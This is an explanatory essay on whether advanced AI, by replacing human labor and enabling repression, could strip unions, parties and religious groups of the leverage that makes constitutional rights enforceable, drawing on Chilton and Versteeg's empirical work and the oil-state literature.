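# Whether advanced AI would remove the organized groups that make rights enforceable

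## How organized groups make written rights costly to break

A constitutional right is a promise in a country's highest law. Some of these promises forbid a government to do certain things to people, such as torture them or stop them from forming a trade union. Others commit it to provide something, such as schooling or health care. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, a summary of their 2020 book, the legal scholars Chilton and Versteeg report that governments tend to respect the rights to unionize, form political parties and practice a religion more when the constitution includes them. They find no such pattern for free speech, free movement or the ban on torture. They attribute the difference to unions, parties and religious bodies, which can respond to violations by imposing serious consequences on the government that people acting alone mostly cannot.

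Organized groups can make written rights hard to break in large part because governments depend on people's work. A group whose members drive the trains, collect the taxes or police the streets can threaten to stop. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do much of this work, rulers might need their people less, and organized groups might lose the means of defending their rights. But AI could also make those groups better at watching the government and rallying support. Which effect is stronger depends on where the groups' power comes from.

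### Why a government would obey a text

A government usually holds most of the force in a country, so a written limit on its power has no obvious enforcer. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) traces this doubt back at least to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who reasoned that a ruler able to make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him. James Madison, who helped design the US Constitution, feared that lists of rights would be "parchment barriers". He thought that if a rebellion alarmed the public as well as the government enough to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention, no written prohibition would prevent it.

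Levinson thinks courts alone can't explain why a constitution is obeyed, since judges have no troops and people with money and guns need some reason to listen to them. A constitution therefore has to be self-enforcing in some sense: those who hold power must have their own reasons to comply. Madison worried mainly about popular majorities, while Chilton and Versteeg start with a government facing its citizens. They argue that such a government hesitates to violate rights when doing so would cause it too much political damage, through protests, lost votes, lawsuits or civil disobedience. Citizens have to inflict that damage, and two problems make this difficult.

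### Agreeing on the line

The *coordination problem* is the difficulty of getting many people to agree that a government has overstepped its limits. Dyevre (2023), reviewing the book in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, quotes its example of hate speech. Some citizens think free speech covers hate speech and others do not, so a law against it looks like an abuse to the first group and like good government to the second.

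The political scientist Weingast modeled the policing of rights as a game of this kind in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) begins with a very small version, which has two citizens, who can stand for two social groups, and a sovereign who controls the government. Suppose that neither group can stop the sovereign alone, but both together can. The sovereign seizes group A's property and leaves group B alone. B has lost nothing and would suffer losses by challenging the sovereign, so it does not act. A expects this and does not act either. The sovereign keeps the property and can do the same to B the next year.

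Two groups can protect their rights against a sovereign by making a pact. In Weingast's game, as Fearon (2006) describes it in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, the groups play repeatedly, and both rebel if the sovereign transgresses against either one. Each group defends the other's rights now because it counts on the other's help later. For this to work, the groups must agree on what counts as a transgression, and a constitution can supply a shared list. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that where ordinary people do the punishing, they need an incentive to take part and a shared scheme for deciding which acts are punishable. The idea also appears in writing about automated decisions, where *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) distinguishes a person's challenge to a decision within the existing legal order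 from a joint public judgment that the order may no longer bind.

In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, Linos finds the word "coordination" a little awkward here. Drivers in the textbook coordination game don't much mind which side of the road they all settle on, whereas people care a great deal whose rights a government protects. Linos accepts that a precise rule still helps by giving people an obvious point to converge on. But many constitutional rules are vague, and Linos doubts that a rule to keep to whichever side "maximizes safety" would help a driver much. This seems right, and Chilton and Versteeg largely agree that a text alone rarely settles the matter. Somebody has to explain what the text means in the case at hand, and people have to believe the explanation.

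### Getting people to turn out

People who agree with each other may still fail to resist, because each would gain by leaving the burden and danger to others. This is called the *collective action problem*.

In Fearon's model, a ruler divides a fixed sum each period between herself and a population of citizens. Each citizen then decides whether to protest, at a personal cost c whether or not the protest succeeds. If at least k people protest, the ruler falls. Suppose each citizen expects everyone else to stay at home. Protesting alone would cost her c without bringing the ruler down, so she stays at home too. Everyone's expectation proves correct, the ruler keeps the whole sum, and no one has a reason to act differently next time.

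People who expect a big crowd also have a reason to stay home. If far more than k people protest, the ruler will fall without any particular one of them, so each could avoid c by not going. A single person's protest decides the outcome only when exactly k − 1 others turn out. As for how large k is in practice, Linos notes that Chilton and Versteeg cite research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, according to which governments find a turnout of 3.5% of the population especially worrying, or 1.75 million people in a country of 50 million.

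Poor information makes coordinated resistance even harder. In a version Fearon examines, where each citizen sees only how the ruler treated her and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler takes everything in every equilibrium. Fearon's remedy is regular elections. If a ruler cancels one, everyone sees it at the same time and can treat it as the signal to act. A large organization could plausibly serve the same purpose between elections, since a union's members all learn of it together when the police padlock its headquarters.

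### What an organization adds

Chilton and Versteeg argue that standing organizations ease both problems. When people are unsure whether the government has broken the constitution, a union or a church can persuade its members, and sometimes outsiders, that it has. When people are afraid to protest alone, the organization can assure them that others will join. Unions and churches have a reason to fight when a government interferes with their own rights, even though they were not founded to protect constitutional rights.

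They can do this only if they keep their members, which the book explains through *selective benefits*, goods that an organization gives only to its members and that keep them loyal and paying. A union member gets a negotiated wage and help in a dispute with the boss. Linos contrasts this with advocacy groups, whose donors receive a thank-you note, some address labels and an occasional invitation. Linos also thinks the book understates the importance of intangible benefits. Religious bodies, for example, offer belonging, purpose and often a reward in the next life. This matters for AI because a sense of belonging may survive the loss of a job even if the benefits tied to that job disappear.

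An organization also needs *legal personality*, meaning that the law treats the group as a single entity with its own rights and debts. Linos quotes the book on what happens without it: individual members have to open the bank account and sign the lease, and they risk personal liability for what the group does; leaders cannot easily hand over to successors; and the group cannot shield its members' names from a government that wants to retaliate. Legal personality helps only as long as the state recognizes the group, and the government that the group may need to resist is often the one keeping the register.

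Established groups also have money and experienced leaders, which take time to acquire. Linos recounts the book's case study of Poland, where new protest groups formed to resist the government's suppression of dissent but failed to stop it. Older organizations do better because an office, a treasury and a second generation of leaders let them hold out longer. Levinson describes a related idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that nineteenth-century British crowds could threaten revolution but could not sustain the threat indefinitely.

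In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) distinguish between organizational and individual rights. People normally exercise *organizational rights* through an organization, such as the rights to form a union or party or to practice a religion. *Individual rights*, such as free speech and free movement, can be exercised alone. Chilton and Versteeg argue that organizational rights create organizations with the incentives and means to protect those rights.

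The boundary between organizational and individual rights is not sharp. People can pray alone, and free speech has its own defenders, such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Newspapers, schools and hospitals have a stake in speech, education and health care. The book's answer, in Dyevre's summary, is that such bodies lack loyal and motivated members, so the state can easily win them over. Linos gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed both schools and places of worship. Religious groups sued and lobbied, and most US states wrote religious exemptions into their distancing rules. Parents were numerous and many had money, but they had no national organization and mostly made private arrangements. Teachers did have unions, which pressed for remote teaching and shorter hours. So an organization protects its own members, and others benefit only when their interests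 coincide. Linos wrote too early to know which restrictions would last, and churches lost several cases at the US Supreme Court, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism but is a weak test of it.

None of this requires a democracy or independent courts, according to Chilton and Versteeg. Rulers like Vladimir Putin or Recep Tayyip Erdoğan use constitutions to expand their powers and want to appear to follow the rules. A well-organized group can take advantage of this desire by pointing to the clause that protects it.

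But a determined government gets its way in the end. Chilton and Versteeg compare rights to speed bumps because they slow a government down but cannot always stop it. They prefer this to lawyers' common comparison of a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. Their book quotes a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state: "The illegal we do immediately, the unconstitutional takes a little longer." Linos points out that a delay is sometimes enough to end a project, because the government's attention moves on.

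### A simple inequality

The reasoning fits into one line. A government violates a right when

G > p × L

where G is what the government gains from the violation, p is the chance that enough people respond together, and L is the loss they can impose if they do. Organizing works mainly on p. L depends on *leverage*, the loss a group can impose on a government by withdrawing something it needs.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the logic. Suppose a government would gain G = 10 by violating a right, and organized groups would respond with probability p = 0.5, imposing a loss of L = 30. The expected loss is 15, which exceeds the gain, so the right holds. Now suppose automation lets the government replace most of the people who would have gone on strike, and L falls to 12. The expected loss drops to 6, and the government gains by violating the right. Better organizing could still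 protect the right, but raising p to 0.9 would bring the expected loss to only 10.8, barely more than the gain. If L falls below 10, better organizing can't protect the right, because even a certain response (p = 1) would impose a loss smaller than the gain.

To deter the government, a group needs the chance of a response, p, to be at least G / L. In the example, that is one third when L is 30 and five sixths when L is 12. A group that loses leverage therefore has to become better organized to keep deterring the government. Because p cannot exceed 1, no amount of organization is enough once L falls below G.

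In practice, other factors can make deterrence weaker or stronger than this suggests. People are probably less willing to strike when a strike no longer hurts, so a fall in L would lower p too. G also varies, and a ruler who expects to lose power altogether may gain enough from a violation to go ahead despite any deterrent. But L is the total loss imposed by everyone who joins in. Two groups that can each impose a loss of 9 might impose 18 together, so a weak group can still deter a government if it finds allies. Some of L also has little to do with labor. Lost votes and public embarrassment can hurt a ruler even if the trains run without drivers, at least while he still holds real elections or cares about looking lawful.

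### Where AI comes in

AI could disable an organized group in three ways. The group could lose its leverage, because the government no longer needs what its members do. It could lose its members and money, as a union would if its trade disappeared and the dues stopped. Or the government could repress it, using AI to find the organizers and break up the group before it acts. Lost leverage lowers L. The other two lower p, and repression also raises the personal cost c that each protester faces. A group can suffer one of these without the others. For example, a congregation may keep all its members after machines have taken their jobs.

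As of December 2026, AI systems do much skilled work on computers. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Many work as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Replacing the staff of a railway, a tax office or a police force would take more than that. *Advanced AI* here means AI able to do most paid cognitive work and, with machines, much physical work, at or below the cost of people. The cost condition matters for L because a government that can replace strikers only at ten times their wages still loses a lot when they walk out.

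## What the evidence on constitutional rights shows

Most of the evidence that organizations make written rights harder to break comes from Chilton and Versteeg themselves. They tested the idea in a 2016 statistical article, expanded the test in their 2020 book, and wrote a 2025 paper suggesting that long lists of rights may be a liability. Other scholars have criticized this work in print but have seldom repeated it.

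### The 2016 study

Countries choose their constitutions, so simply comparing those that have a constitutional right with those that don't is misleading. A government that already tolerates unions gives up little by promising to tolerate them, so the promise and the tolerance will tend to appear together even if the promise changes nothing.

In their 2016 article, Chilton and Versteeg tried to get around this for six political rights in 186 countries: the rights to form parties, form unions, associate, practice a religion, speak freely and move freely. For each country and year, they recorded whether the constitution contained each right and how far the government respected it. They took the measure of respect from the Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project, which scores governments from 0 (severe restriction) to 2 (little or no restriction).

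Chilton and Versteeg then estimated how inclined each country was to write rights into its constitution. As they explain in the 2014 working paper behind the article, they used the rights that countries had adopted since 1946 to calculate a yearly "ideal point" for each country on a scale of this inclination. From the ideal point, they estimated the probability that a country would have a particular right, and they matched countries on that probability. They could then compare a country that had a union clause with one that was about as likely to have it but did not.

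The final step was an ordered logit, a statistical model for outcomes in ranked categories. It estimates how much the clause changes the probability of each score, without assuming that the gap between 0 and 1 is as big as the gap between 1 and 2.

In the working paper, a constitutional right to form parties lowered the yearly probability of severe restriction by 3.2 percentage points, and a right to unionize lowered it by 3.0. Rights to free expression and free movement showed no significant effect. Rights to association and religion showed effects, but these did not hold in some robustness checks, which rerun the analysis under different assumptions. The published article reports the same overall difference between organizational and individual rights.

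These effects are small. A country that kept a union clause for 30 years would have, on average, about one fewer year of severe restriction than a matched country without one. That roughly fits the idea that constitutional rights slow governments down but don't stop them.

The matching also does not directly account for union strength. It balances countries' general taste for rights, but a country can have unusually strong unions without an unusual taste for rights in general. Strong unions might win both the clause and decent treatment, in which case the clause would appear to have an effect that the unions produced. That would weaken the case for putting such clauses in constitutions, but it matters less for the question about AI. If the organizations do all of the protecting, losing them would be at least as damaging.

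### The 2020 book

The book left out association and added freedom from torture, education and health care, for a total of eight rights. In *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg describe how Versteeg hand-coded every national constitution in force in 1946 and every later amendment or replacement. The dataset grew to cover 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Over that period, the number of constitutional rights rose from 4 to 24 at the tenth percentile of countries and from 38 to 62 at the ninetieth.

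For each right, the study makes four increasingly demanding comparisons, illustrated with the right to unionize. Countries with this right protect it slightly better than countries without it. Countries that adopted it protected it notably better from the year of adoption onward than in the five years before.

Chilton and Versteeg use a *stacked event study* to test whether the adopters would have improved anyway. It compares each adopter, over the eleven years centered on adoption, with countries that did not change the same right in that period. Respect for workers' rights rose in the adopters while it gradually fell in the control countries. The fourth comparison is a regression on the same sample that adjusts for other factors that might influence both adoption and practice, and for fixed differences between countries, years and events. The relationship between adoption and practice stayed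 positive and statistically significant.

They also ran ten regression models for each right. Adding an organizational right to a constitution was associated with better treatment of the organizations concerned, while respect for individual rights changed little after their adoption.

Dyevre points out that the control group helps account for outside influences such as international pressure, since pressure on every country would raise respect for rights in the control countries too. It helps less with influences specific to the adopting countries at that time. Rights spread fastest in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and a country leaving one-party rule may legalize unions and write a union clause into its constitution in the same year for the same reason. An improvement that begins in the year of adoption fits this explanation rather well, because a union would usually need time to use a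 new clause against a government. But many of the same new constitutions presumably promised free speech, and speech did not improve in the same way. General political liberalization therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it's possible that liberalization reached parties and unions but not speech.

The lack of an effect for free speech is also less conclusive than it looks. Chilton and Versteeg report in *Turkey’s Wikipedia Ban and Popular Support for Violating Constitutional Rights* that 186 countries had free speech in their constitutions by 2010, but only 41 placed no restrictions on it in practice. Very few countries without the clause were left for comparison, so a benefit as small as the three points for unions would be hard to detect.

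### Two survey experiments and a Polish failure

Governments risk little by violating individual rights if citizens don't mind, and Chilton and Versteeg tested whether they do. On April 29, 2017, the Turkish government blocked Wikipedia, allegedly because the site portrayed Turkey as a sponsor of ISIS and Al-Qaeda. That September, a survey firm interviewed a representative sample of 1,335 people face to face. The interviewers told a randomly chosen group of them that the ban clearly violated the constitution.

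When asked in general terms, 93 percent of respondents said the government should not violate the constitution. But support for the ban was 39 percent among those who heard nothing about a violation and 47 percent among those who heard about one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among people who had voted for the AKP, President Erdoğan's party, support was 66 percent in the first group and 88 percent in the second. Chilton and Versteeg presume that these voters thought the ban must be important if the government was willing to break the constitution for it. The Constitutional Court eventually ruled against the ban in December 2019, apparently to avoid a humiliating decision by the European Court of Human Rights.

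*The Methods We Used to Study the Effectiveness of Constitutional Rights*, by Chilton and Versteeg, briefly describes the American experiment on torture during a hypothetical terror threat. According to Dyevre, respondents' support for torturing suspects for information barely changed when they were told it would violate the Bill of Rights.

Both experiments support the claim that a constitution's text alone does little to turn people against their government, but they don't test the other half of the theory, that organized groups make rights enforceable. Both concern individual rights, so they cannot show whether people would react more strongly to a violation of union or religious rights. The respondents also heard about the violation from a stranger conducting a survey, whereas the theory depends on members hearing about it from an organization they already trust. An experiment in which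 a union told its own members that the government had broken the constitution would be more informative.

Chilton and Versteeg meant their case studies to fill this gap. They interviewed more than a hundred people in five countries, asking about unions in Tunisia, parties in Myanmar, religion in Russia, free speech in Poland and health care in Colombia. Linos reads the failure of Poland's new protest groups as evidence that long-established organizations protect rights much better than new ones.

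The inference is plausible, but the Polish case is weak evidence for it. The groups may have failed because they were new, because the right was an individual one, or because the government would have defeated any opponent. A better test would compare them with an old Polish union or church that faced the same government over a similar grievance. Dyevre complains that the Polish and Colombian studies contain too much narrative detail and that their relevance to the argument is hard to see. Linos views the Colombian study more favorably. Colombia's courts are famous for enforcing social rights, so if the right to health care has serious limits even there, it probably does elsewhere.

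### How far to trust the pattern

The most basic objection is that nobody assigned these rights at random. Chilton and Versteeg quote the legal scholar Holger Spamann, who thinks that comparing countries can almost never prove cause and effect by itself, and that statistics presented as such proof will probably mislead more than they help. Chilton and Versteeg answer that the question is too important to abandon just because no single method can settle it, and that several imperfect methods together can do better than one. They concede that their regressions cannot establish cause and effect. Their book also examines the constitutions of Native American tribes in the United States, which Dyevre describes as an interesting quasi-natural experiment, one in which events outside the researchers' control come close to random assignment.

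Similar doubts apply to the wider field. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, assess selected studies from four areas and conclude that those on constitutional rights often identify causes too weakly to justify more than limited confidence. Chilton and Versteeg (2021) reply in the same volume of the journal, in *Measurement and Causal Identification in Constitutional Law*. They describe how researchers have addressed these problems, argue that the mixing of methods their critics recommend is already well underway, and suggest that only a systematic review could judge a whole literature fairly. That last point is a reasonable response to unfair selection of studies, but it doesn't strengthen any particular estimate. Lawfare's *Do Constitutional Rights and Human Rights Matter?* goes further, rejecting the idea that comparing many states'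 promises with their behavior can settle whether rights matter.

The CIRI scores come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Dyevre asks whether the State Department's reports can be trusted and whether reporting habits have changed over time. The stacked event study partly addresses these concerns, since a general change in strictness would affect adopters and controls alike. It would not remove a bias tied to the adoption itself, such as US officials giving a friendly government credit for its new constitution. Organized groups could distort the scores in the other direction. A union can tell an embassy that the police have raided its office, while a prisoner under torture usually can't tell anyone, so violations of union rights may be easier to count. If new clauses encourage unions to report more, the true benefit of a union right would be larger than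 the measured one.

Chilton and Versteeg counted only rights that appear in a constitution's text, although courts sometimes recognize others. To check this choice, they compared their coding with other datasets and surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries, who also reported on rights the text does not mention.

Linos asks whether rights can be sorted by how much organizational support they have. The right to associate is hard to classify. It concerns joining groups, so its effect should resemble that of the right to unionize, yet its effect in the earlier study was fragile. One could reply that the right covers every kind of club and therefore gives no particular organization a strong reason to defend it. That may be true, but the theory is harder to test if it can explain either result.

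The book covers only eight rights, so how each one is classified matters a lot. If three of the eight had succeeded by pure chance, the probability that they would be exactly the three organizational ones is 1 in 56. That would be fairly strong evidence if the book were a new test, but the 2016 article had already covered five of the eight, and Chilton and Versteeg had published a separate article on torture in 2015. Dyevre lists rights that the book leaves for future work because reliable measures are often missing, including property, equal treatment and a fair trial. These would make a better test if someone classified them before looking at the results.

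The rights also differ in ways that have little to do with organizations. Education and health care are expensive. Torture happens out of sight, often at the hands of officers whom the government may not fully control. Legalizing a party or registering a union is a visible decision that a ministry can make quickly. Perhaps governments keep the promises that are cheap and easy to check. The union result fits both this explanation and the organizational one. Free speech is some evidence against the first, since letting people talk is also cheap and censorship is often easy to see. The organizational explanation also has a little support from elsewhere. Linos mentions that the political scientist Beth Simmons, in a book on human rights treaties, thought religious rights were more likely to be enforced than fair-trial rights because the people who care about fair trials are few and powerless.

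In 2023 the Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies published a symposium on Chilton and Versteeg's book. It opened with *Organized Constitutional Rights and Individual Freedoms* (Dotan 2023) and included comments by Shai Dothan, Tom Ginsburg and Lee Epstein, who recommends the book as a model of empirical legal research. In their reply, *Beyond Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg (2023) accept that the field needs better data on constitutional rights. They discuss how courts interpret and enforce the text and how different groups mobilize, and they acknowledge that theoretical questions remain open, including about the courts. In separate work they found little evidence that independent courts improve respect for rights, but Dyevre notes that this finding depends on matching, which they admit in the book requires heroic assumptions. The 2014 estimates for parties and unions also depend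 on matching.

Dyevre calls the book's evidence the strongest available on whether constitutional rights work, but warns against treating the findings as settled until other researchers replicate them. As of December 2026, no independent replication of the comparison between organizational and individual rights seems to have appeared. The pattern for unions and parties is probably real but modest, and the pattern for religion is less certain. The explanation seems to be a good hypothesis with some case evidence behind it.

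### Longer lists of rights, weaker protection

A union clause may help unions, but Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that adding many more clauses to a constitution can make rights less secure. A government with a limited budget cannot fulfill eighty promises, so it picks among them. Rights also conflict, and a longer list gives a ruler more chances to violate one right in the name of another. The paper's example is Russia, where Vladimir Putin justified restrictions on speech as protection for religion, children and the family.

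This would worsen the coordination problem, since citizens will find it harder to agree that a violation has occurred when the government can cite the same constitution in its defense. A long list of rights can lower p in the earlier inequality.

To test the argument, Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained and compared the total with the country's Human Rights Score, a statistical estimate of how well a government treats people. The data cover up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. An increase from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile in number of rights was associated with a score about half a standard deviation lower. They also followed 96 newly adopted constitutions. Countries in the quarter with the most rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest.

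They acknowledge that they cannot prove causation, because nothing like a natural experiment has changed the length of many constitutions. Political trouble could easily produce both a long list of rights and a poor record of protecting them. Chile shows how trouble might lead to a long list. In 2019 a small rise in metro fares set off mass protests, and politicians agreed to a new constitution in the hope of ending them. The convention produced a draft with one of the longest lists of rights in the world, which voters then rejected. A survey of more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before the vote found that they saw no trade-off between having more rights and protecting them. That belief helps explain why constitutions keep growing, though the survey does not show whether it is wrong.

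The result is compatible with the earlier finding because the Human Rights Score comes mainly from records of torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, and contains little about unions or parties. A union clause could help unions in a country where a long constitution makes things worse for prisoners. But the paper is evidence against responding to AI by writing a new right for each new danger. If no group is able to defend it, another clause may do nothing, and it may give the government one more excuse.

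### Applying the result to AI

One limit on using these findings to forecast the effects of AI is that they show organizations protecting their own rights. Respect for the five individual rights in the book did not improve after countries adopted them, even though many of those countries must have had unions and churches that could in principle have fought for them. Linos adds that when the religious rights of a majority and a minority conflict, the better organized side typically wins.

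An organized group that defends its own interests sometimes helps other people by accident. Linos recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Israeli government planned to restrict movement mainly in cities with many infections, most of which were Arab or ultra-Orthodox. Ultra-Orthodox leaders had enough political influence to make the government back down. Arab residents presumably benefited too, but only because the same plan threatened both groups. In an automated economy, a strong church might keep its own services open and do nothing for a banned union.

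This limit also narrows the possible loss. If constitutional text never gave free speech much protection, there is little such protection for AI to remove by weakening organizations. Free speech would still depend on elections, courts, habits and public opinion, as it does now. AI could damage those too, but the research on organizational rights offers little evidence about how.

The other, more serious limit is that every government in the data, in every year, needed large numbers of people to grow food, run factories, collect taxes and carry weapons. The estimates therefore describe what a union or party clause does when L includes the withdrawal of people's work. They cannot show what such a clause would do if a government could replace nearly everyone, because the data include no such case.

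The cross-country statistics also don't measure leverage. They record whether a constitution contains a right and how people are treated, so the explanation for the link has to come from theory and case studies. Strikes could explain it, but so could lawsuits, lost votes and bad publicity. Linos suggests that one generation of leaders repeats the language of rights because polite society expects it, and the next grows up believing it. Advanced AI could remove most of the effect if strikes explain most of it. If the effect comes mainly from belief, much of it could outlast the need for workers, at least while leaders who hold that belief stay in office.

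Researchers could use existing data to check whether union clauses have less effect in countries where the government depends less on its people's work. Examples include *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from resources like oil rather than on taxing that work. A weaker effect there would suggest that leverage matters. But rentier states are an imperfect guide to advanced AI, because they have always had to hire soldiers, police and clerks.

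## Whether rulers would stop depending on their people

Several writers argue that rulers treat people tolerably because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. Advanced AI could supply the labor, revenue and force instead, they argue, and rulers would then need almost no one and have less incentive to respect organized groups.

The conclusion also holds only if nothing else gives rulers a comparable reason to listen to their people, an assumption the argument's supporters don't always state. Votes, powerful rivals or public ownership of the AI might give them such a reason.

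### What rulers get from people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how rulers depend on their people. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed them. Governments built schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. They suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep states responsive, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

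Rulers could stop depending on their people without planning to. A government might automate because rival states are doing so, because software costs less than clerks, or because machines don't form factions. Each decision could look sensible, and services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that law drafted by AI could become too complex for people to use, which would hurt any group that defends itself by citing the law.

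*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could weaken a state's financial reason to invest in its people. A state builds schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property earn more and pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI, a school would no longer pay for itself. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If rich countries' sources of revenue start to look like Saudi Arabia's, they think, those states are losing their reason to invest in their people.

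Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, treats lost economic incentives as one danger among several in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A small group might also use AI to seize power, or to confuse the public so badly that nobody organizes in time. Hadshar worries most about these dangers in combination. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes labor as a valuable thing that nobody can seize from a person, short of locking them up. An electrician, for example, can still wire a house after the government freezes the union's bank account.

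*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the opening post of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, puts more weight on force. Political power has always required soldiers, police and officials willing to serve and taxpayers willing to pay. Autonomous machines and data centers may soon let a state do without much of this cooperation. Ball borrows Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" and concludes that people can lose their say even while they keep voting. The views in the post are Ball's own, not OpenAI's.

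These writers disagree about who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect a few people to control the machines, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose control too, because they would rely on AI to advise them and to draft and interpret laws. If a few people are in control, an organized group can still try to vote them out, sue them or turn them against each other, but winning an election may change little if no person is in control.

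They also differ in confidence. Drago and Laine present the curse as the default outcome, while Hadshar calls extreme concentration of power far from guaranteed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) expects the mutual dependence between owners and workers to end if AI and robots become capable enough, but presents the catastrophic version as unlikely.

### Whether organizations would outlast the dependence

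*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that strong organizations would hold rulers back once the state stopped needing their members' work. It starts from research that describes civil society, the rule of law and established parties as a "protective belt" around democracy, and hypothesizes that this belt's strength comes from material conditions. Industry gathered workers in cities, where they could organize and strike, while mass armies and broad taxes gave ordinary people other kinds of leverage. Without those conditions, the same organizations might keep their offices and legal status but have little to threaten anyone with.

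If this is right, a group that loses leverage may then lose its members too, since people join and fund organizations that can win things for them.

The post concedes that no single accepted theory explains which of these changes produced democracy. Churches organized people long before factories did. Early modern parliaments could bargain with kings even when most people had no vote, largely because kings needed money. Many powerful organizations seem to have gained their power because rulers depended on them in some way, but not necessarily for mass labor.

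### Oil states as a test

Because no state yet runs on advanced AI, Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine both draw comparisons with rentier states, especially oil exporters.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, adjusting for income, religion, its earlier score and other factors. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower as a result. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and sends less money straight to the treasury.

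Ross then tested explanations for the oil effect. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and adding taxes to the model reduced the oil effect by 17 percent. Lower taxation may therefore explain some of the effect, but apparently not most of it. Oil money might also let a government grow so large that independent groups never form. Ross had no good measure of such groups, so he used the size of government instead. Countries with larger governments made less progress toward democracy, but adding government size to the model left the oil effect unchanged. Either oil doesn't work mainly by crowding out organizations, or the size of government is a poor measure of that crowding out.

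In a footnote to the study, Ross reports that oil lost its statistical significance when he used fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself over time. Oil states differ from other states in many lasting ways, and those differences might explain the whole result. Haber and Menaldo (2011) pressed this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to block democracy. They judged that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources.

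Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before roughly 1980. No country produced much oil per person until 1918, and for decades afterward a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the industry and took the profits. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the effect of oil appeared even with fixed effects.

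So it seems to matter who receives the income, which complicates the comparison because AI profits go first to companies. A government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies has to bargain with them. The public may have no part in that bargain, but it still limits what the ruler can do.

If oil income helps autocrats stay in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least a decade. Their democracy scores had shown no unusual trend before the peak. Fifteen years after it, the scores had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common. Andersen, Hamang and Ross are cautious about causation, but this is some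 of the best evidence for the theory, because permanent differences between countries can't easily explain it. It is also discouraging as a guide to AI because, as Drago and Laine point out, AI does not run out as oil does.

Other researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, and in some places oil may have helped new democracies survive. Ross's own figures give their argument some support, since accounting separately for the Arabian Peninsula cut the oil effect by about 60 percent. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* criticizes the poor data behind much of this research. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents”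 and Political Development*, think the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. They mention studies suggesting that oil stabilizes whatever regime is already in place. If AI income worked that way, it would entrench democracies as well as dictatorships.

Guyana's recent political crisis also counts against blaming oil too quickly. The country discovered huge offshore oil deposits in 2015, and its government later delayed a required election and refused for five months to accept defeat. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) point out that the crisis began before oil production was fully under way. They attribute it to winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country and to the parties' weak commitment to democracy. But the large revenues are still very new, so we can't yet tell from Guyana what decades of them would do.

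Rulers who don't need their people's taxes can still differ widely in how they treat them. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could give them much less reason to fear revolt. Generous spending also wouldn't by itself show that organizational rights were safe, because a ruler can build clinics without giving up autocratic power, as in Oman.

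Oil income since about 1980 has probably helped some autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies.

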